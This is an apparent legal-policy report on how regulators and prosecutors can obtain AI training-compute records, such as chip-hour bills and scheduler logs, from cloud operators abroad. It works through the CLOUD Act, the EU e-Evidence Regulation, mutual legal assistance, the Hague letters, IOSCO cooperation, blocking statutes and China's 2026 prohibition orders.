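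The agreements cover serious crimes, meaning those with a maximum sentence of at least three years. British and Australian orders may not target American citizens or companies, or anyone located in the United States. If British prosecutors suspected that a Singaporean developer had defrauded investors in London by lying about its training compute, they could directly order an American operator to hand over the developer's checkpoints. If the developer were American, they would have to use another route. A British regulator that only wanted to check a compute filing could not use the agreement against either developer.

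An American prosecutor could use the same agreement to seek billing records from Nscale in London for a cluster in Norway. The agreement would remove British legal barriers to disclosure, but the prosecutor would still need an order that binds Nscale under American law.

### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

The e-Evidence Regulation similarly lets an authority in one EU member state order a "service provider" (here the operator, not the developer) in another to produce data within 10 days, or within 8 hours in an emergency. The authority can also order the operator to preserve data for 60 days, with one 30-day extension. The regulation has applied since August 18, 2026, in every member state except Denmark, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*.

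Who may issue an order depends on the type of data requested. Salgado, Propp and Giacometti (2026) explain in *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* that a public prosecutor can demand subscriber data without a judge. The regulation defines subscriber data to include billing data and the type and duration of the service, so the lease and much of the chip-hour bill probably qualify. Network and session records are more likely to be traffic data. A judge must issue or approve an order for traffic data or content, and the suspected offence must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or be on a short list of mainly computer crimes.

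it-daily's *EU E-Evidence Regulation Now Fully in Force* lists cloud and hosting companies among those covered. A bare-metal operator might still contest that. The regulation covers data-processing services only if storage is a defining part of the service, and such an operator could say that its customers pay for arithmetic. The argument is weak if the lease includes the disks that hold the training data and the checkpoints, as a lease for a large cluster usually does.

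An operator has a better defence if it offers the service only outside the EU. The regulation applies only to operators that offer services in the EU, and it excludes data about services they offer only elsewhere. Nscale could say that it supplied the Glomfjord chips in Norway, which is not a member state, to a Singaporean company. If the regulation covers a service, it applies wherever the operator stores the data.

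The main difficulty for a compute regulator is that the EU's E-evidence Regulation applies only to criminal cases. Its full title, printed in eucrim's *E-evidence Regulation and Directive Published*, refers to evidence "in criminal proceedings". National judges and prosecutors issue orders under the regulation or approve those of other national investigators. The AI Office is not a national authority and brings no criminal cases, so it cannot issue an order, however serious the breach of the AI Act.

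Even prosecutors may have trouble at first. Each operator must name an establishment or representative in the EU to receive orders. Member states should have passed the national laws governing this by February 2026, but Salgado and colleagues found in June that many had not, which left authorities unsure where to send an order. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reported in August that gaps remained in the Netherlands and many other countries. An operator that ignores a valid order can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover, but another member state's authorities may first have to enforce the order.

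### Getting the customer's consent

A regulator without criminal powers can ask the developer to consent to the operator disclosing its data. The US Stored Communications Act allows a provider to disclose both records and content with the customer's consent, and a signed release also lifts the operator's contractual duty of confidentiality. Criminal investigators often start with the customer too. Under US Justice Department policy, prosecutors should seek a business's data from the business itself where they can, and Daskal wants Congress to put similar rules into law.

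The AI Office cannot question Aolani, but it can use an Article 91 request to ask the developer for its usage records from every operator. It can also suggest that the operators send the records directly to the Office, so that the developer has no chance to edit them. The Act doesn't clearly oblige a developer to sign a release allowing this, but a developer that refuses must still supply the information some other way.

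The company on the contract has to sign the release. For the Glomfjord chips, that would be Spring, the Singapore affiliate; Nscale could reasonably ignore a letter from the parent company. If there is a reseller between Spring and Nscale, it has to sign too. The release should name the contracts and dates, and cover bills, power readings, switch counts, maintenance-system data and any utilization counters. Operators may keep detailed measurements for only a few weeks, so the preservation request should go out before negotiations over the release's wording begin.

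### Reports that operators make without a demand

All of these routes require an investigator who already suspects something. The US Commerce Department once proposed a rule that would have required operators to report large training runs routinely.

The rule proposed on January 29, 2024, would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. (IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, is the rental of basic computing resources such as processors and storage.) Under a separate section on large AI models in the text, reproduced as the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, when a foreign customer trained a model that could help with cyberattacks, the operator would have had to report the customer, the chips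 used, the expected start and end dates, and the estimated number of operations. This would have given Commerce a compute figure from a source other than the developer. The rule would not have covered Nscale and Aolani, except where they resold an American company's service.

Commerce seems never to have finished the rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the training reports. The identity checks rested on a separate order from 2021, so in principle they could still have gone ahead. But in January 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer drafted a bill that would have required Commerce to write customer-verification rules within 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which suggests that no such rules existed.

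The bill that Gottheimer introduced in June is much milder. It would let operators voluntarily tell Commerce when they suspect that a customer associated with an American adversary is misusing their services. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), a release from Gottheimer's office, says operators run a legal risk if they do this now, because the law generally bars them from giving customers' content or records to the government. In the same release, co-sponsor John Moolenaar describes the bill as requiring operators to verify their users, which fits the January draft better. The U.S. House of Representatives' official record of the *Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes a bill "to provide for exceptions", and it would mainly amend the provisions on voluntary disclosure.

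The Cloud Security Act would do little to settle a disputed compute figure. An operator has no reason to report a lawful lease, and normally doesn't know what compute total the developer gave a regulator. The bill also doesn't cover American or European developers, who can misreport their compute too.

Export controls already produce more information. The November rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centers to check who owns their customers. Data centers already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must also obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. An application would presumably have to include the customer's identity and the amount of computing power it receives. A US investigator might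 obtain such a file from the bureau, but a foreign investigator cannot rely on getting it, because US law restricts the release of licensing information.

The rule applies to the chips because BIS's authority over the cloud service itself has been doubtful. When the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate remote access directly. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* warns that the Senate version covers companies when they rent bare machines but not when they train on a managed platform, where the operator runs more of the software. The Senate version would therefore leave out the leases on which operators usually have the best records.

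### What operators object to

Operators say customers will not trust a company that reports on them. Heim and colleagues reply that operators already hold most of the useful records, that the duties would fall on a small number of very large customers, and that banks and airlines have long kept records and checked identities for governments. They suggest that regulators could get high-level usage data on request, while the details stayed confidential unless enforcement or legal proceedings required them. This is a good answer for ordinary customers, but less reassuring for a developer whose rivals would like to know when its next big run started and how many chips it used, since the high-level data would show both.

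Operators also have reason to fear that governments will use a power beyond its intended purpose. Daskal writes that Britain used its CLOUD Act agreement with the United States to support a demand that Apple decrypt data, although the Act bars such agreements from creating new decryption duties. A compute law could reduce that fear by listing the records an operator must supply and barring their use for other purposes.

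Conflicting laws are a stronger objection, because an operator can face penalties whichever law it obeys. An American warrant for data in Frankfurt may conflict with Article 48 of the EU's data-protection law or Article 32 of its Data Act. Under the e-Evidence Regulation, an operator can object that an order would make it break another country's law, and a court then weighs both countries' interests. Investigators can often avoid the conflict by asking only for lists of machines, hours and power readings, which need not contain personal data, though some countries also restrict business information.

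The remaining complaint is that customers will move to foreign rivals. Heim and colleagues accept that oversight could make it harder for American operators to sell abroad, especially to foreign governments, and that developers may move their work to countries with looser rules. They conclude that such a system needs many countries to join. The November export rule also reduces the problem, because it depends on the chips and not on the operator's nationality. Nscale and Aolani both rent out Nvidia chips, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid the ownership checks by leaving Microsoft for either of them. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires the recipient to screen remote users even for certain chips that the US allows to be sold to China. A developer could still avoid these checks by renting Chinese-made chips from a Chinese operator, and an investigator who wanted those records would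 probably have to ask the Chinese government.

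## Asking the host government for legal assistance

A host government can compel companies to hand over records that a foreign investigator can only request. Chinese police can search a Chinese operator's offices, and a Malaysian court can order a cloud company in Johor to produce its bills. Mutual legal assistance (MLA) is the formal procedure by which one state asks another to use such powers on its behalf, often under a treaty. According to the British government's guidance, *Mutual legal assistance*, states use MLA to investigate and prosecute criminal offences, generally to obtain material that police forces can't share informally, especially when someone must be compelled to provide it.

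An MLA request therefore starts with a suspected crime, and a wrong compute figure is not in itself a crime under any of the four compute laws. Suppose a developer that wants to sell shares in New York states in its prospectus that it trained its main model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would keep the model below the EU's threshold. American prosecutors suspect that the true figure is 3 × 10^25 and open a fraud investigation. The developer rented its chips from an operator in Johor that does no business in the United States. The US and Malaysia have had an MLA treaty since 2009, so the prosecutors can ask Malaysia for the operator's records.

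Some investigators have no legal assistance treaty with the host country. Mei (2026) points out in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* that the EU and China have no judicial assistance treaty designed for data. France and Spain have general treaties with China on criminal matters, but these don't help the European Commission, which doesn't bring criminal prosecutions. A state can also ask for help without a treaty, and the host helps if its own law allows this and it expects the same in return.

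### From the draft to the returned file

The prosecutors first draft a request that sets out the facts, the suspected crime, the records they want and what those records would prove. Choosing the records can be difficult, partly because few prosecutors know what a scheduler is. Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026) surveyed EU judges and prosecutors about their work in 2024, and 30% said that working out which data they could request was one of their three main problems with non-EU countries. In the Johor case, the prosecutors should name the lease, the affiliate that signed it and the dates, and ask for the monthly chip-hour bills and the scheduler's list of jobs. If their only ground for suspicion is an energy figure that looks high, Malaysia may treat the request as a fishing expedition.

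The draft then goes to the country's central authority, the office that sends and receives such requests. In the United States this is the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, and in Malaysia it is the Attorney General. *Cloud Digital Forensic Readiness* (Akilal and Kechadi, 2025) traces a request in the opposite direction, from a foreign police force to an American cloud company. The request passes through the foreign central authority, the Office of International Affairs, a federal prosecutor's office and a judge before it reaches the company, and the data comes back through both central authorities. A compute case can wait a long time in these offices because they also handle requests in murder and kidnapping cases.

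Most compute cases that fail will fail when the host government reviews the request. Malaysia's Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters Act 2002 lists fairly typical grounds for refusal. Under its dual criminality requirement, the Attorney General must refuse a request if the act would not have been an offence in Malaysia. Officials normally judge this by what the person did, even if the two countries name the offence differently. Deceiving investors is a crime in Malaysia too, so the prospectus case should pass. A request about a developer's failure to report compute would be refused, because Malaysia has no such reporting duty.

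A lie to a foreign regulator is harder to classify. Malaysia's Penal Code punishes anyone who is legally bound to inform a public servant and knowingly gives false information. To test whether the lie is a crime in both countries, an official has to imagine the same events in Malaysia and decide whether to assume that the reporting duty applies there too. If the official assumes it does, the lie is a crime in both countries, but otherwise the developer had no duty to report and this offense does not cover the lie.

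Under the Malaysian act, the Attorney General must also refuse a request if the offence is not grave enough, or if the investigator could reasonably get the records another way. The developer has its own logs, so the prosecutors should explain what they asked it for and why its answer was not good enough. Finally, the Attorney General must refuse if helping would affect Malaysia's sovereignty, security, public order or other essential public interests. A requesting state can do little about a refusal on that ground. A host government that has approved billions of dollars' worth of data centers may worry that helping would weaken their customers' confidence. If the cluster also serves the government's own ministries, it has a reason to refuse that is easier to defend.

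If the request passes the review, the host government's lawyers usually need a court order, which the operator may oppose. Local law sets the standard for granting it. For checkpoints on an American operator's disks, a judge would require probable cause, which prosecutors from countries with a lower standard often find hard to show.

Local officers then collect the records without knowing the case. They may accept a summary spreadsheet instead of an export from the scheduler, or take the wrong affiliate's files. Of the judges and prosecutors in the survey, 37% listed partial replies among their main problems with non-EU countries. The request should therefore specify file formats and include written questions for one of the operator's engineers. Some treaties let the requesting state's officials be present when the request is carried out, if the host agrees.

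Before Malaysia provides evidence, the requesting state must undertake to use it only for the criminal matter in the request, unless Malaysia's Attorney General consents to another use. Without that consent, the American prosecutors could not pass the bills to California's Attorney General or the EU's AI Office, even if the bills proved that the developer had misled both. The prosecutors can ask for consent, preferably in the original request. If they drop the fraud case without having obtained it, the compute regulators may know that the evidence exists and still be unable to use it.

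A few agreements let regulators request mutual legal assistance (MLA) themselves. Under a 2003 agreement between the EU and the US, national administrative authorities can ask for help if they expect to prosecute or to refer the case to prosecutors. A regulator that plans only to impose a fine does not qualify, and neither does the AI Office, because it is not a national authority.

### How long requests take

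The published figures for response times are old. Akilal and Kechadi repeat an earlier estimate of six weeks to ten months for a request to the United States. A Council of Europe committee's review in 2013 and 2014 found response times of 6 to 24 months, according to a law firm's summary, *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*. The newer survey gives no durations, but 73% of its respondents listed the length of the procedure among their main problems with countries outside the EU.

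| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Prometheus, a common monitoring program, deletes utilization readings (default setting) | 15 days |
| 36,000 B200 chips reach 10^26 FLOP at 35% utilization | 41 days |
| 2,304 B200 chips reach 10^25 FLOP at 35% utilization | 64 days |
| Amazon's cloud deletes its standard history of account activity | 90 days |
| MLA request to the US (older estimate in Akilal and Kechadi) | 6 weeks to 10 months |
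| MLA request, Council of Europe assessment, 2013–14 | 6 to 24 months |
| Malaysian companies must keep accounting records | 7 years |

DeepSeek reported that it completed the main training stage of its V3 model in under two months. A request sent on the first day of such a run would probably produce nothing until long after the run ended. By then the utilization readings may be gone, unless somebody copied them or changed the default settings. Scheduler logs can last longer. Slurm, a widely used scheduler, keeps its job records until an administrator sets it to delete them. But if the customer ran Slurm on rented machines, the records disappear when the operator wipes the disks.

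In the survey, 41% of respondents had asked a foreign service provider for data in 2024 and found it already gone. Another 43% had made no such requests, so about 72% of those who did make requests had this problem. Of those who had it, 34% said it had significantly affected the outcome of their case. These figures mostly concern phone and internet users' data, and a provider has more reason to keep the records of a customer who pays millions of dollars a month.

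### Letters from one court to another

A court can also seek evidence abroad through a letter rogatory, which asks a court in another country to take evidence for it and does not depend on a crime. Traditionally these letters pass through foreign ministries, and the US State Department warns that they can take a year or more. The Hague Evidence Convention of 1970 shortens the process by having each member state name a central authority to receive them. Lexis+ notes that such letters are commonly used in civil and commercial matters, while mutual legal assistance (MLA) is used in criminal ones.

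The AI Office cannot send a letter of request under the Hague Evidence Convention because it is not a court. California's Attorney General could sue a developer under SB 53 and ask the judge to send one. Singapore, Norway, Britain and China are all parties to the convention, but Malaysia had not joined as of 2025, so a request about the Johor cluster would have to go through diplomatic channels. American courts can order a company in the lawsuit to produce documents without first using the convention, so a letter is mainly useful for getting evidence from an operator that is not a party to the case.

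Countries disagree about whether a government's suit for penalties is a "civil or commercial" matter. Britain has interpreted the term broadly. In 1989 the House of Lords, then its highest court, let a Norwegian court obtain evidence in London for a dispute about tax on a dead shipowner's estate. That precedent helps a Californian investigator who wants Nscale's bills, although a claim for penalties is closer to a criminal case than a claim for tax is.

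A state may refuse a Hague letter if it thinks its sovereignty or security would suffer, but not merely because its own law would not allow the underlying claim. Malaysia is not a member, but if it were, its lack of a compute law would not by itself justify refusal. Many members restrict requests for documents before trial. An English court, for example, will order a witness to produce only particular documents, so it could order the monthly invoices under a named lease but not "all records of training".

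The United States offers foreign investigators more help than the convention requires. A federal statute lets a foreign tribunal, or anyone with an interest in its proceedings, ask an American judge for documents held by a person or company in the judge's district. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the statute covered a competition investigation by the European Commission, but left the judge to decide whether to grant the request. The Commission had told the Court that it did not want the help, and the judge later refused the request.

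By analogy, the AI Office could ask a judge in Seattle for an American operator's records of a lease. The order might cover scheduler entries that California's Attorney General could not demand, because the Stored Communications Act's limits on releasing such records apply only when the recipient is an American government body. It could not cover the contents of the customer's disks. Nobody has publicly tested this route under the AI Act, but it looks better than mutual legal assistance for a regulator with no crime to investigate.

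### Regulators helping regulators

Securities regulators have their own system for obtaining records from one another, based on the *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002) among members of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). Each signatory promises to give the others the fullest help its law permits. It will hand over documents from its own files, require people and companies to produce other documents, and take statements. It may not refuse a request on the ground that the conduct would be legal in its own country, which removes the dual-criminality problem. Signatories also declare that no domestic secrecy or blocking law should stop them from supplying the records the agreement lists.

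They can still refuse a request if it would require them to break domestic law, or on grounds of "public interest or essential national interest", but they must give reasons. They can also refuse if prosecutors in their own country have already charged the same people over the same facts. The agreement is not legally binding.

It works anyway, partly because a regulator has to prove its powers before it can sign. Teams from other regulators check its laws against a questionnaire, and IOSCO requires signature for full membership. By the end of 2024, 130 of the 157 eligible members had signed. They exchanged information 6,359 times that year, about 12 times as often as in 2006. The total counts exchanges, not successful cases, and includes those made under a stronger agreement from 2017. The SFC's *IOSCO EMMOU* describes that agreement as adding audit papers, telephone and internet records,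 and compelled interviews. Malaysia signed it in May 2025, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU* (2025).

This gives the American investigators in the prospectus case a second way to get evidence from Johor. The original agreement covers "misrepresentation of material information" about securities, so the US Securities and Exchange Commission could ask its Malaysian counterpart for the operator's bills. The US commission would have to show that the compute figure mattered to investors, which is plausible if the company also told them that the model had no systemic-risk duties in Europe. The Malaysian commission would need power under Malaysian law to question a cloud company that sells no securities.

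A compute regulator cannot use this system because the agreement covers only securities and derivatives law. A signatory that wants to use documents for an unrelated purpose needs the consent of the regulator that supplied them. The AI Office could ask a European securities regulator to seek that consent, but the case would have to begin as a genuine securities investigation.

AI authorities would need a similar agreement of their own for compelled information. The founding mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched in November 2024, doesn't commit members to compel companies' records for one another. It describes a technical forum for research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries. Most institutes couldn't keep such a commitment, because they test models with developers' consent and have no power to demand documents.

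Article 78 of the AI Act is more useful. It lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an arrangement that protects it. With such an arrangement, the AI Office and South Korea's ministry could compare the compute figures that a developer gave each of them. If the developer reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP in Brussels and 2 × 10^26 in Seoul, they could ask it to explain the difference. But the article covers information that an authority already holds, and doesn't oblige either side to collect more.

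An IOSCO-style entry test would also exclude most candidates. Malaysia has no compute regulator that could sign an agreement. The AI Office could promise to question developers, but under Article 91 of the EU AI Act it could not promise to get bills from data center operators, the records a foreign investigator would most often want.

### The two cybercrime treaties

The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 already lets its members ask one another for electronic evidence of any crime. Its Second Protocol would speed this up, mainly for subscriber information and traffic data, and would let investigators send some requests directly to service providers. By October 2026, 52 states had signed the protocol and four had ratified it, one short of the five needed for it to enter into force, according to the list in the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime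 Convention*. Norway, Britain and the United States have signed, while Malaysia, Singapore and China have not. Hungary and Costa Rica, the latest to ratify, require a prosecutor, judge or other independent authority to issue or supervise direct orders to their providers, according to Verdragenbank's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime has more of the relevant countries but is further from taking effect. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories and three ratifications out of the 40 it needs. Verdragenbank's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, and shows that China and Malaysia have signed. The United States has not. Governments have not even settled the rules for the treaty's future meetings, according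 to Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*

A false compute report could come under either treaty if filing it is a crime. The UN treaty covers sharing evidence of ordinary crimes only if they are "serious", meaning that they carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Lying to a US federal agency would qualify because its maximum is five years, but a breach of the AI Act alone would not.

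Both treaties also require members to criminalize computer-related forgery, which could matter if a developer tampers with its records. Under the Budapest Convention, forgery must at least cover deception about who produced the data, and countries may extend it to false content. A developer that edits an operator's scheduler log and passes it off as the original has probably committed forgery everywhere the treaty applies, but sending a false spreadsheet under its own name may be forgery only in some countries.

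### When a request is still worth sending

Investigators can ask for data to be preserved long before they are ready to ask for the records. Under the Budapest Convention, a member can use contact points that are open day and night to ask another member to preserve specified computer data. The host must keep the data for at least 60 days and, once the full request arrives, until it decides on that request. It can't insist on dual criminality at this stage for offences the treaty defines, such as computer-related forgery. For other offences, a member may reserve the right to refuse if it expects the full request to fail that test. Ordinary fraud is a crime in both France and Norway, so a French prosecutor who suspected fraud in connection with the Glomfjord run could ask Norway to preserve the operator's logs that week and spend the next month on the full request. Britain's guidelines for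 foreign authorities, *Requests for Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters*, also include a procedure for preserving data.

A full request makes most sense for records that should still exist after two years, such as leases, invoices, bank payments and electricity bills. Together, these can set an upper limit on the compute. If the Johor operator billed the developer for only 500,000 B200 hours, the chips could have performed at most about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, and the prosecutors would have to look for another cluster or close the case. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, so it can wait for a court in Seattle, but it would need other evidence if the case depended on a utilization reading that the operator deleted after 15 days.

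Assistance is also worth requesting when the host has its own reasons to investigate the operator. Singapore, for example, is already looking into Megaspeed's chips and may collect leases and delivery records for that case. A foreign prosecutor could then ask for copies, which is much less work for the host than a new search. The host may still make the prosecutor wait until its own case is over.

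## When foreign law forbids disclosure: blocking statutes and data-localization laws

A host government that declines to collect the records may also forbid the company to send them. The investigator usually hears of such a ban from the developer's lawyers, who reply that the logs exist but that sending them abroad would break the law of the country where they are stored. The lawyers are sometimes right, but in other cases the law they cite covers only personal data, or requires a permission that the company has not applied for.

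### What each law forbids

A blocking statute forbids people or companies from complying with a foreign state's orders or handing over information for its proceedings. A data-localization law requires data to stay in a country or restricts its transfer abroad. Most of these laws were written with sanctions, lawsuits or privacy in mind, so they vary in how well they apply to compute records.

| Law | Trigger | Penalty | Chip-hour bills | Training logs |
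|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Decree 835 | The Justice Ministry finds a foreign measure improper | Inspections, correction orders, lawsuits; trade, data and travel limits and fines for defying a prohibition order | Yes, if the measure demands them | Yes, if the measure demands them |
| China, Data Security Law, Article 36 | A foreign court or enforcement body wants data stored in China | Up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000), loss of license | Yes, if stored in China | Yes, if stored in China |
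| France, Law 68-678 | Someone seeks or supplies business or technical information as evidence for foreign proceedings | Six months in prison, €18,000; €90,000 for a company | Yes | Yes |
| EU, GDPR, Article 48 | A foreign authority orders the transfer of personal data | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Only names and contact details | Only user names and the like |
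| EU, Data Act, Article 32 | A foreign government seeks non-personal data that a cloud operator holds in the EU | Set by each member state | Arguable | Yes, if on the operator's disks |
| Switzerland, Penal Code, Article 271 | Someone performs an official act for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission | Up to three years in prison or a monetary penalty; at least one year in serious cases | Depends on who collects them | Depends on who collects them |
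| China, Decree 834 | Someone gathers supply-chain information in China in breach of Chinese law | Enforcement under other laws; trade, investment and entry bans for discriminatory conduct | Possibly, with chip orders | Unlikely |

Decree 835, which China's State Council (its cabinet) published on April 13, 2026, forbids compliance with particular foreign measures. In *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis finds few new legal concepts in the decree and says it systematizes tools that Beijing had built since 2020. Those tools were mostly for answering sanctions, but the decree can also block an investigation.

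Article 36 of the Data Security Law applies without an announcement. It bars organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or enforcement body unless the Chinese authorities approve. The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, which includes both bills and training logs. The authorities can also fine the responsible employee up to 500,000 yuan, so an investigator should consider that risk before pressing an engineer in Hangzhou for a file. The article applies only to data stored in China, so it doesn't cover logs that the Singapore affiliate keeps on its own servers, even though the parent is Chinese.

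France's blocking statute forbids anyone to request, look for or supply "economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical" information as evidence for foreign proceedings, except under a treaty or another law. That covers almost everything a compute investigator wants. Since 2022, a company that receives a demand for such information has had to report it to an office in the economy ministry, which gives an opinion within a month. Prosecutors have rarely used the law. In the best-known conviction, from 2007, a court fined a lawyer €10,000 for seeking information for a lawsuit in California.

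Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, matters less than developers' lawyers sometimes suggest. Under it, a foreign order to hand over personal data has no legal force in the EU unless it is based on an international agreement, though the transfer may still be lawful on other grounds. The main personal data in a scheduler log is the user name of the engineer who submitted each job. The company can replace these names with codes, or delete them if investigators don't need to know who ran the jobs. Deleting is safer, because a code still counts as personal data while the company keeps the key linking it to a name.

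Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires an operator to take steps to stop foreign governments from getting non-personal data where disclosure would conflict with EU or national law, for instance on trade secrets. If no treaty applies, the operator may comply only when the foreign legal system requires a reasoned, proportionate and specific order, lets a court review the operator's objection, and lets that court consider the interests that EU law protects. Even then, it should send only the minimum data required. A South Korean order for one developer's scheduler entries in Frankfurt might meet these conditions, but an order for every customer's entries probably wouldn't. The article may not cover the operator's own invoices, because the operator could argue that the article applies only to data it holds for customers. A developer that keeps logs on its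 own server in Paris can't cite Article 32, which binds only providers of data-processing services.

Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code protects the state's monopoly on official acts, so the content of a file hardly matters. A Californian investigator would need a permit to question an operator's engineer in Zurich. Companies can generally send their own documents to a foreign proceeding, but doing so is riskier when the foreign order carries a criminal penalty or the documents identify other people. In 2021 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an asset manager who had given client files to the US Justice Department. Article 273 separately punishes passing business secrets to foreign authorities, and an operator in Zurich can waive this protection for its own secrets but not for its customer's.

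Decree 834 mainly concerns supplies. Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026) describes investigations and countermeasures against foreign companies that disrupt supply to Chinese ones. But the decree also lets the authorities act against anyone who illegally collects supply-chain information in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026*. A consultant who called Chinese server makers to ask how many chips they had shipped to Johor would be taking a risk. Asking a developer for its own training log looks safer, at least under this decree.

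Ordinary localization rules seldom prevent a company from sending a training log abroad. Malaysia's general data-protection act covers only personal data. Under Chinese rules from March 2024, a company must put data through the security assessment for "important data" only if the authorities have told it, or announced publicly, that the data is important, so a developer can usually send a log from Hangzhou to its own engineers in Singapore. It would probably need approval under Article 36 to send the same file to the EU's AI Office, because the recipient is a foreign enforcement body. If a Chinese cluster also did military work, the authorities could classify its logs as state secrets, and an investigator would have little prospect of getting them.

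### China's order of May 15, 2026

China has publicly used Decree 835 twice, both times against the European Commission. The earlier case involved Nuctech, a scanner maker whose European subsidiaries had refused to give EU inspectors access to mailboxes on servers in China. The Commission opened an in-depth investigation in December 2025, and China's Ministry of Justice issued Announcement No. 5 on May 15, 2026.

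Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* translates the short announcement in full. After investigating with the Ministry of Commerce and other departments, the ministry found that the EU's cross-border investigative actions against Chinese entities in the Nuctech case were an "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction measure". The announcement bars any organization or individual from carrying out the measure or helping to do so, and it took effect immediately.

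The ministries explained their reasons separately in answers to the press. The Ministry of Justice said the EU had clearly violated international law by arbitrarily demanding "broad and unnecessary information located within China". The Ministry of Commerce said the EU had compelled Chinese banks to cooperate and asked them for information unrelated to the case. Both cited a January 2025 finding that the EU's practices under its Foreign Subsidies Regulation were trade and investment barriers.

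Decree 835 requires the ministry to consider whether a measure breaks international law, whether the conduct has an appropriate connection with the foreign state, whether the measure harms China or its citizens and companies, and any other relevant factor. Mei notes that the ministries didn't mention the connection, though he thinks they implied it was inadequate. That factor is awkward for them because the Commission had addressed its demand to companies in Warsaw and the Netherlands about business in the EU.

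Lawyers disagree about whom the ban binds. China Justice Observer's *China Rejects EU Data Demands in First Case Countering Foreign Improper Jurisdiction* (2026) and Morrison Foerster both read it as covering organizations and individuals in China. Squire Patton Boggs' *China’s first prohibition order targets the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation* points out that the sentence imposing the ban names neither a class of addressees nor a territory, and argues that the real targets are third parties whose help the Commission needs. In a compute case, those could be a bank that paid for the chips, a cloud operator, or an accounting firm with an office in Shanghai. Mei thinks enforcement against European companies with no assets in China would be largely symbolic.

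The ban covers everyone, but only Chinese citizens and organizations may apply for an exemption. Under Article 6, given in Chinese and English in Sinocism's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), they may apply to the Ministry of Justice if they genuinely need to comply because of special circumstances. They must set out the facts, their reasons and how far they need to comply, and any approval covers only a specified scope. Nuctech's parent could apply, but the wording might exclude its Dutch subsidiary or a British operator.

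The sanctions are less direct than many summaries suggest. The longest list is in Article 17, which provides for exclusion from public procurement, limits on trade, on data transfers and on entering or leaving China, and fines of no stated amount. These apply to anyone who defies countermeasures or violates a "prohibition order", which the ministry issues under Article 13. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* distinguishes a prohibition order, which is aimed at particular organizations or people, from a public announcement under Article 6, and says that no such order had been published. But Squire Patton Boggs calls the May announcement a prohibition order. If CMS is right, a company that sent the mailboxes to Brussels would first face an inspection of its premises, an interview and an order to correct its conduct.

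It could also face a lawsuit, because Article 14 lets Chinese citizens and companies sue anyone whose compliance with an improper measure harms them. Similar claims already exist under China's older law against foreign sanctions. Morrison Foerster describes two cases in which the energy company Haiyue sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks for about $40 million, plus interest, after the banks froze a transfer because of US sanctions. Both cases were pending when the firm wrote.

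Foreign companies that help carry out an improper measure risk being put on a new "malicious entity list". Listing can bring asset freezes, visa bans and a ban on receiving data from China. Under Article 8, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*, these consequences can extend to companies controlled by a company on the list. The translation calls the new list one of "unreliable entities", which is also the name of an older list. CMS knew of no public use of the new list so far.

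### From Nuctech to JD.com

As far as anyone has reported, the May order did not lead the EU to drop the Nuctech case. In late May the Commission opened an in-depth investigation into the Chinese retailer JD.com's takeover of Ceconomy, the German owner of the MediaMarkt electronics shops. On August 19, China's Ministry of Justice issued another order, Announcement No. 8, with almost the same wording as the May order and the same complaint about "extensive and unnecessary" demands, according to Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026).

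The next day, a Ministry of Commerce spokesman objected to demands the EU had made of banks in China and asked for more government-to-government dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026). CMS notes that the announcement did not dispute the EU's right to review the deal, try to halt the review, or specify which requests were excessive. A bank that received an EU questionnaire could not tell from the announcement which questions it was allowed to answer.

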